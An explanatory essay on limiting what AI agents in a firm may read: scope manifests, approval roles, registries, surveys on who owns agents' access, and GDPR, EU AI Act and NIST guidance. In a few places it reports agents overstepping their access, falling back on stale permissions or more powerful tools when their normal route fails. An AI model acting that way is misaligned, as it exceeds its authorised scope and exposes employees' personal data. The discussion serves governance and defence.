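Much over-provisioning begins when a team requests a broad role to save time. For instance, a team that wants to try out the benefits assistant within two weeks could ask the owners of two sites for read access and wait for both to reply, or ask one administrator for a role that covers everything. The broad role looks harmless for a trial with ten users, but if the trial succeeds, the firm may open the assistant to all its staff without revisiting the role.

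If the firm already has a document search tool whose account can read all five segments, a developer can connect the assistant through that account without asking anyone for access.

Sometimes the platform offers no narrower permission. The Notes server that Hasan and colleagues installed needed only one database, but it required access to the whole disk. Flagging this in a registry would be correct, but refusing the server wouldn't create a narrower permission. The owner would have to get the notes another way, such as exporting them to a folder, or do without the agent.

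*Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026) lists causes of unnecessary app permissions that have less to do with haste. Developers who need one of several related permissions may add them all. The documentation on which one they need is often incomplete or out of date. When updating an app, developers may also overlook a permission that a later version of Android no longer requires. The review suggests that developers would fix these errors more easily if their tools warned them about unnecessary permissions. A similar warning could help agent builders when they choose a role, while it is still easy to pick one with fewer permissions.

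Old file-sharing mistakes add to an agent's excess access without any change to the agent. If somebody at the invented firm shared a salary spreadsheet with all staff four years ago, any employee could have opened it, but perhaps nobody knew it existed. An assistant that searches everything its user can open may now quote the spreadsheet to an employee who asks about pay bands.

Access also outlasts the need for it. If the assistant's owner adds access to medical leave data for a three-month project, keeping it after the project ends breaks nothing, so it stays. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* notes that excess permissions generally persist because their holders never use most of them. An agent may be different, since Yang and colleagues' results suggest that it could start using an old permission after its normal route fails a couple of times.

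### What narrower access costs

The strongest reason to give agents broad access is that it helps them finish more work. When Wu and colleagues simply removed the excessive actions from the 95 skills that SkillScope had correctly flagged in its trial, only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks (57.8%) still finished, because an action that is excessive for one request can be essential for another. For example, a code-review skill might send its report to an outside service, which is excessive if the user wants a summary on screen but necessary if the user asks it to share the report.

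Wu and colleagues then kept the actions but attached conditions, so the agent would perform them only when the current request called for them. All 249 tasks finished, and 236 gave equivalent results. Protection was weaker, however, because 31 of the original 279 excessive actions still took place. They attribute this partly to agents overlooking the new conditions among a skill's other instructions.

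*Android Permissions Remystified* describes an older test of AppFence, a system that let Android users withhold data from an app or give it false data. Doing so broke functions in a third of the apps that AppFence's developers tested. Agents might cope better with missing data, since an agent that can't open a file can look for another source or ask the user, whereas an app usually has one fixed way to get its data. But an agent might also turn to a more powerful tool if it has one, which would be worse.

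Both experiments removed access that some tasks needed. Like Noyan's test, they show the drawback of using one list for varied work, but they don't show any drawback to removing access that no task uses. The benefits assistant would answer every question about pensions, insurance and leave just as well without the board papers, so the firm can remove its access to them at once.

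## Who decides what an agent may read, and who answers for it?

An administrator could remove the benefits assistant's access to the board papers in a few minutes, but first somebody has to decide that the assistant doesn't need them. In many organisations, nobody is clearly responsible for that decision. *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a World Economic Forum guide produced with the consultancy Capgemini, treats this as the main obstacle to wider use of agents. Organisations can increasingly describe what an agent is able to do, but often have no consistent way to decide what it may do in a particular job.

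### One request, followed through the firm

Suppose the head of benefits, who owns the assistant, wants it to tell employees how many days of paid sick leave they have left. The obvious way is to add the medical leave segment, with its 2,500 documents, to the manifest. That one extra line involves six decisions, which the firm could divide like this:

| Decision | Who makes it | Who else takes part |
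|---|---|---|
| State the agent's purpose | Head of benefits | Staff who answer these questions now |
| Judge what it needs (N) | Head of benefits and the owner of the leave records | Engineers, on what is technically possible |
| Set the ceiling (C) | Head of risk, for all agents of this kind | Data owners, security and privacy staff |
| Approve the manifest | Head of benefits, head of risk and the owner of the leave records | Engineers, who confirm that the controls work |
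| Review it later | Owner of the leave records and someone who didn't approve it | Head of benefits, who defends each entry |
| Grant an exception | Head of risk, until a fixed date | Owner of the leave records, who can refuse |

The purpose has to be specific enough to exclude some data. For example, "Tells employees how many days of their own paid sick leave remain" lets people ask which data the agent needs for that task, while "Answers benefits questions" could justify almost any segment.

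The manager who owns the leave records knows that the medical leave forms contain diagnoses and doctors' letters, and that a separate table lists each employee's remaining leave days in one row. To answer a question, the assistant needs one row of that table and none of the 2,500 forms. The engineers might never have found this out, because searching the forms would also have produced plausible answers.

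The head of risk should set the ceiling before anyone asks for a particular manifest. If the ceiling bars staff assistants from reading leave records, the head of benefits can ask to change it, but that is a separate and larger request because it would affect every agent of that kind.

At a later review, whoever wants to keep the access should have to justify it. If the head of benefits can't explain why the assistant still needs an entry, that entry should be removed. Some changes call for an immediate review, as described earlier, but a review on a fixed date can also find entries that the assistant gradually stopped needing, without any event to prompt a review.

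Exceptions are for cases the ceiling didn't anticipate, such as a two-week migration that requires the assistant to read an old archive. SpruceID, a company that sells identity software, advised NIST that a request for extra access should make sense to a reader who hasn't seen the conversation that led to it. An approver can then judge the request hours later, and an auditor can judge it the next year. "Read the old leave archive until 14 March, to check that the balances moved correctly" meets that standard.

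### Why the builders shouldn't approve the scope alone

The people who build an agent have good reason to request more access than it needs, because they hear the complaints when it has too little, while most of the harm from a leak falls on others. Engineers also tend to know which permission makes the software work, but not what else that permission gives access to.

Accountants deal with a similar conflict by not letting the person who requests a payment approve it. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended much the same for computer systems in 1975, under the name "separation of privilege". A lock that needs two keys, held by different people, is safer than a lock that needs only one, because a single mistake or deception isn't enough to open it.

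The second key could belong to the security team, but its staff are unlikely to know that the forms contain diagnoses or that the table of balances exists. The owner of the data knows this, and has also made promises to the people the data describes, for instance that only the leave team would read a doctor's letter.

The World Economic Forum's guide gives data owners a smaller role. They work with engineers on monitoring data quality and on the system's constraints. The deployment owner, who answers for the agent's results, and the risk owner approve a release, along with any security or compliance staff the case requires. An organisation could therefore follow the guide without getting approval from the manager of the leave records.

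Data owners are biased toward refusing access, because they gain nothing when an agent works well and may be blamed if it leaks data. The guide calls for a way to escalate disagreements between the people who run an agent and those who own its risk, and a data owner's refusal needs the same route. A deadline for the owner's answer also helps, as long as a missed deadline doesn't count as consent.

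The other objection is delay. If the invented firm had 40 agents with three segments each, it would need 120 data-owner approvals, which would take 40 hours at 20 minutes each. Much of that time would be wasted on material such as the staff handbook, which every employee can already open. Owners could approve such segments once for all staff agents. If these made up two-thirds of the entries, about 13 hours of individual review would remain, mostly for segments that could cause someone harm.

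Employees can now build simple agents without an engineer, and the guide suggests starting the formal process when such an agent begins to interact with the organisation's systems, work across teams or do something with serious consequences. That is late for controlling data access if the employee has already connected a trial agent to payroll, so it would be safer to start when an agent first reads anything its builder doesn't own.

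### Who owns agents' access in practice

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body. The Alliance asked them which team is mainly responsible for how agents log in and gain access to systems, and whom their organisation holds responsible when an agent does something unintended.

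| Mainly responsible for agents' access | Share | Held responsible for an unintended action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 28% | Security or IT | 28% |
| Development or engineering | 21% | Development or engineering | 25% |
| IT | 19% | Business or product owners | 18% |
| Identity and access team | 9% | Several teams together | 9% |
| No clear owner | 9% | The user who started the agent | 6% |
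| | | Unsure | 15% |

Of the respondents, 47% said security and IT together control agents' access, but only 28% said those teams take responsibility when an agent goes wrong. Some of that gap is reasonable, since an agent can misuse access it properly needs. But it also means one team could grant access and another could take the blame for it.

Aembit, which sells software for managing agents' access, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The respondents work in IT and security, and heads of benefits or owners of leave records might have answered differently. With 228 answers, the seven-point gap between security and development could be due to chance. The question was about access to systems in general, so the results don't show who decides whether an agent needs a particular set of documents.

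In a second Cloud Security Alliance survey, published by the identity company Strata (2026), security was in charge of agents' access at 39% of organisations, IT at 32% and AI teams at 13%. Only 28% could trace agents' actions back to a human sponsor across all their environments. In a third survey, run with another vendor, 78% of organisations lacked policies for creating AI identities (Cloud Security Alliance, *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities*, 2026). The ownership percentages in the first two surveys differ too much to rely on, but in both, no one team owns agents' access at more than half of organisations.

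### What European data-protection law requires

The strictest legal limits on what an agent may read apply to personal data, and they are older than agents. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, contains these rules:

- Purpose limitation. An organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not then use it in ways incompatible with them. The firm collected its medical forms to administer leave. Working out an employee's remaining sick leave fits that purpose, whereas letting an assistant search the forms for anything staff might ask probably doesn't.
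- Data minimisation. The data must be "limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. If one row of a table answers the question, the forms are more than necessary.
- Data protection by design and by default. The organisation must build in measures so that, unless somebody chooses otherwise, it processes only the personal data each purpose needs. The rule expressly covers how accessible the data is, as well as how much the organisation collects.

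The last rule comes close to requiring G = N for personal data. The firm could therefore be in breach if the benefits assistant has access to payroll it doesn't need, even before the assistant opens a payslip. It is less certain how strictly a regulator would apply this, because the rule requires "appropriate" measures. Health data has further protection, and an organisation needs a specific legal ground to use it at all.

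None of this obliges a firm to write a manifest, sign it or keep a registry. But the firm must be able to show that it follows the principles, and a dated list of segments with a purpose beside each one would help. A firm that breaks the basic principles risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The GDPR doesn't protect board papers that contain no personal data, even if a leak would be very damaging.

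The law also affects who may approve a manifest. Many organisations must appoint a data protection officer to advise on compliance and monitor it. The officer may not hold other duties that conflict with this role. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that deciding the purposes and methods of data processing can create such a conflict. The officer should therefore advise on the assistant's manifest but leave its approval to others.

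### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to how risky their use is. High-risk uses, listed in Annex III, include recruiting staff, deciding on promotion or dismissal, and monitoring performance. An assistant that explains sick pay probably isn't covered by the list, but it probably would be if the firm had it pick out employees whose absences looked suspicious.

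High-risk systems must record events automatically. An organisation that uses one, which the Act calls a deployer, must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. These duties help people reconstruct what an agent did, but the Act doesn't require anyone to list the data an agent may read or compare that list with the agent's credentials.

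Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, as Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. It also moved a further set of deadlines to August 2028. The requirements for risk management, data governance and human oversight stayed the same. A separate duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system took effect on 2 August 2026 and can cover a benefits assistant. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated by its research service in October 2026, confirms that the Act applies in part and will take full effect in 2028.

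Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the EU's rules for high-risk AI excessive and calls the changes to them "more cosmetic than real", because the EU delayed the rules without fixing them. The delay makes little difference to a firm writing manifests for agents that read personal data, since the GDPR's limits already apply.

### What NIST advises

NIST's work on agents is advisory. Booth and colleagues asked the public questions in their February 2026 concept paper and imposed no duties. Several questions concern problems described in earlier sections, such as how to tell whether a user may see an answer that an agent assembled from several sources.

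The paper excludes retrieval-augmented generation (systems that only look up documents to help a model answer) from the project, so a benefits assistant that did nothing else might also be excluded. The boundary isn't sharp, though, because the paper's definition of an agent includes gathering further context while working, and one of its proposed cases is an office agent with managed access to several data sources. The first phase also excludes agents from untrusted outside parties.

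The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for a November conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST plans a demonstration project based on the responses. It has also published a series of blog posts, including Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) in October, and in September it finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens (NIST, 2026). The NCCoE now takes comments on a rolling basis but has yet to produce the practice guide that the paper names as the project's final product.

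Searches for these documents should include "SI" as well as "AI", because an executive order of 29 September 2026 told US federal agencies to use "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). Existing legal definitions haven't changed so far.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners have given more direct advice. According to Enterprise Security Tech, their guidance recommends giving every agent a distinct identity and tightly scoped privileges. A commentator in the same article goes further and wants a human owner to approve what each agent may do and which systems it may access.

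### Voluntary frameworks

The World Economic Forum offers the fullest account of who should sign what. Its Agent Capability and Authorization Profile is a written authorisation for one agent in one workflow, so a firm that used the same software for benefits and for payroll would write two. The profile has seven sections:

- A, identity and scope: what the agent is for and what it must not do.
- B, operating context: its users, systems, classes of data and jurisdictions.
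- C, authority: which actions it may take freely, under conditions or never.
- D, controls: how software enforces those limits.
- E, evidence: the tests it must pass before release or before it gets more authority.
- F, monitoring: incidents and changes.
- G, sign-offs: who approved it, and when they must do so again.

For the sick-leave request, the table of balances would go in section B. Section C would let the assistant read only the row of the person asking. In section D, the engineers would name the software that enforces this, such as a row filter in the database. The deployment owner and the risk owner must both approve the draft before building starts and sign again before release.

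The profile is stricter than a policy document because section D isn't complete until each limit in section C has a technical control that nobody can bypass in normal operation. It also forbids relying only on another AI system to check a critical limit. But its completion tests don't compare the agent's actual access rights with the data the profile lists. An organisation would have to add that comparison, which is the central part of the registry's check.

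For now, the profile is a document for people to read. The guide predicts that it will become machine-readable, so that software can compare versions and enforce them. Until then, someone has to translate section B into a manifest, and the two can become inconsistent. Storing the manifest's hash in the profile would at least reveal later changes to the manifest.

FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, covers similar ground in mitigation MI-18 of its AI governance framework, which applies least privilege by limiting each agent to the interfaces, tools and data that its function strictly requires. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes "Identity and Privilege Abuse" in its top ten for agentic applications. A firm can use the OWASP list to persuade a head of benefits that the risk is real and MI-18 to show engineers what to build,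 but it still has to work out for itself whether the assistant needs the leave forms.

### One registry or several?

The World Economic Forum warns that a single flaw can affect many agents at once because they run on the same underlying model. If an organisation has a central registry, somebody can find every affected agent with one search. But an attacker who takes over the registry could approve any manifest.

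NIST points out that a complete registry is also hard to maintain when employees run agents on their own computers. Strata found that only 21% of organisations have a real-time inventory of their agents, so for most the more immediate task is to get one registry working.

Large firms may end up with several registries anyway, because suppliers such as Microsoft keep them for their own platforms. The benefits assistant might then appear in two registries with different manifests. This works if the firm names one registry as the authority for each agent and treats the other records as copies.

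No single body has the authority to run a registry for all organisations. The World Economic Forum's guide discusses an "agent passport", a set of claims about an agent's identity and permissions that another organisation's software could verify. SpruceID wants authorisation policies to be signed files that any system can check for itself, which would make a shared registry less necessary. Both proposals leave open whose signatures to accept. A company that sells agents and also runs a registry could use it to disadvantage its rivals' agents. Outsiders also get little assurance from a firm that vouches for its own agents.

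Verified permissions can also conflict. In the guide's example, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent work under different spending limits or approval rules. Each might have a valid manifest from its own organisation, and there is no agreed way to decide which rules prevail.

### Who may read the manifest?

Employees might reasonably want to know whether the assistant can open their medical forms, and so might an insurer that exchanges data with the assistant. The GDPR entitles employees to learn why the firm uses their data and who receives it, but not to read an agent's manifest.

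An attacker could learn from a full manifest where the firm keeps payroll, which agents can open it and which tool versions those agents use. The most useful entry to a competitor might be a folder named after a planned acquisition.

Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles is that a protection mechanism should not depend on attackers being ignorant of its design. If the payroll site refuses the assistant's requests, it will refuse them whether or not the manifest is public. This is a good argument for publishing the format of manifests and the rules for checking them, but a weaker one for publishing the entries, because real systems contain mistakes and attackers could use the list to decide where to start looking for them.

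The firm could avoid most of the conflict by telling all staff in plain words which kinds of data the assistant reads, and giving auditors the complete manifest in confidence. This is compatible with what two industry coalitions told NIST. Kotz, in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, reports that they want the binding of identities and the terms of delegation to be open to audit, so that an organisation can reconstruct a failure and assign responsibility for it.

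The selective disclosure described earlier is of limited help here because the insurer wants to know what is absent from the manifest, and any hidden entry might be payroll. The firm would have to prove that no hidden entry is payroll, or have a mutually trusted auditor read the whole list.

### Does a signature shift the blame?

If the firm signed a manifest that listed payroll, the supplier can argue that the firm chose the risk. The same record can also protect the firm, depending on what went wrong. In each case in the table, the assistant has revealed salaries. The last column is a judgement of who would probably be questioned first, since contracts and courts would settle the rest.

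| What the record shows | Who has most to explain |
|---|---|
| The manifest listed payroll without a good reason | The people who approved it |
| The manifest omitted payroll, but an administrator had granted access | The firm's administrators and whoever ran the check |
| The manifest and the credentials both excluded payroll, but the supplier's tool reached it through another account | The supplier |
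| The manifest listed payroll because the product wouldn't run without it | The supplier and the firm's approvers |

A signature makes little difference to the employees whose salaries leaked. Under the GDPR they can claim compensation from the firm, which decided how to use their data, and the firm can then try to recover the money from its supplier. The World Economic Forum compares agents with new employees and observes that agents have no clear legal status and no reputation to lose, so the agent can't bear any of the blame.

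The AI Act can also move duties towards the deployer. Mills (2026) writes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that an organisation takes on the obligations of a provider, the party that develops a system or puts it on the market, if it rebrands or substantially modifies someone else's system, or repurposes it for a high-risk use. Signing a manifest isn't one of these triggers, but a manifest's history could show when the purpose changed. If the firm added performance reviews to the assistant's scopes in May and began using its answers to decide promotions in June, the May change would be strong evidence of repurposing.

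The worry about false comfort is better founded. In Baron's survey, 57% of respondents were moderately or very confident that their agents had clear identities and properly scoped access, while 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need, so at least 31% gave both answers. They may have meant that other organisations' agents have too much access, or they may feel confident about their own process without having compared the access it grants with what their agents need.

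Approving manifests can become as automatic as clicking through the permission prompts described earlier. The World Economic Forum's guide adds that reviewers may lack the expertise to question what they see, or may defer to the system they are supposed to supervise. It recommends rotating approvers and giving them regular practice cases with known answers. For manifests, a firm could mix ten test requests a year in with the real ones, each with one deliberate fault, such as the payroll site's identifier in place of the handbook's. If the approvers approved four of the ten, the firm would have reason to recheck the real manifests they had signed.
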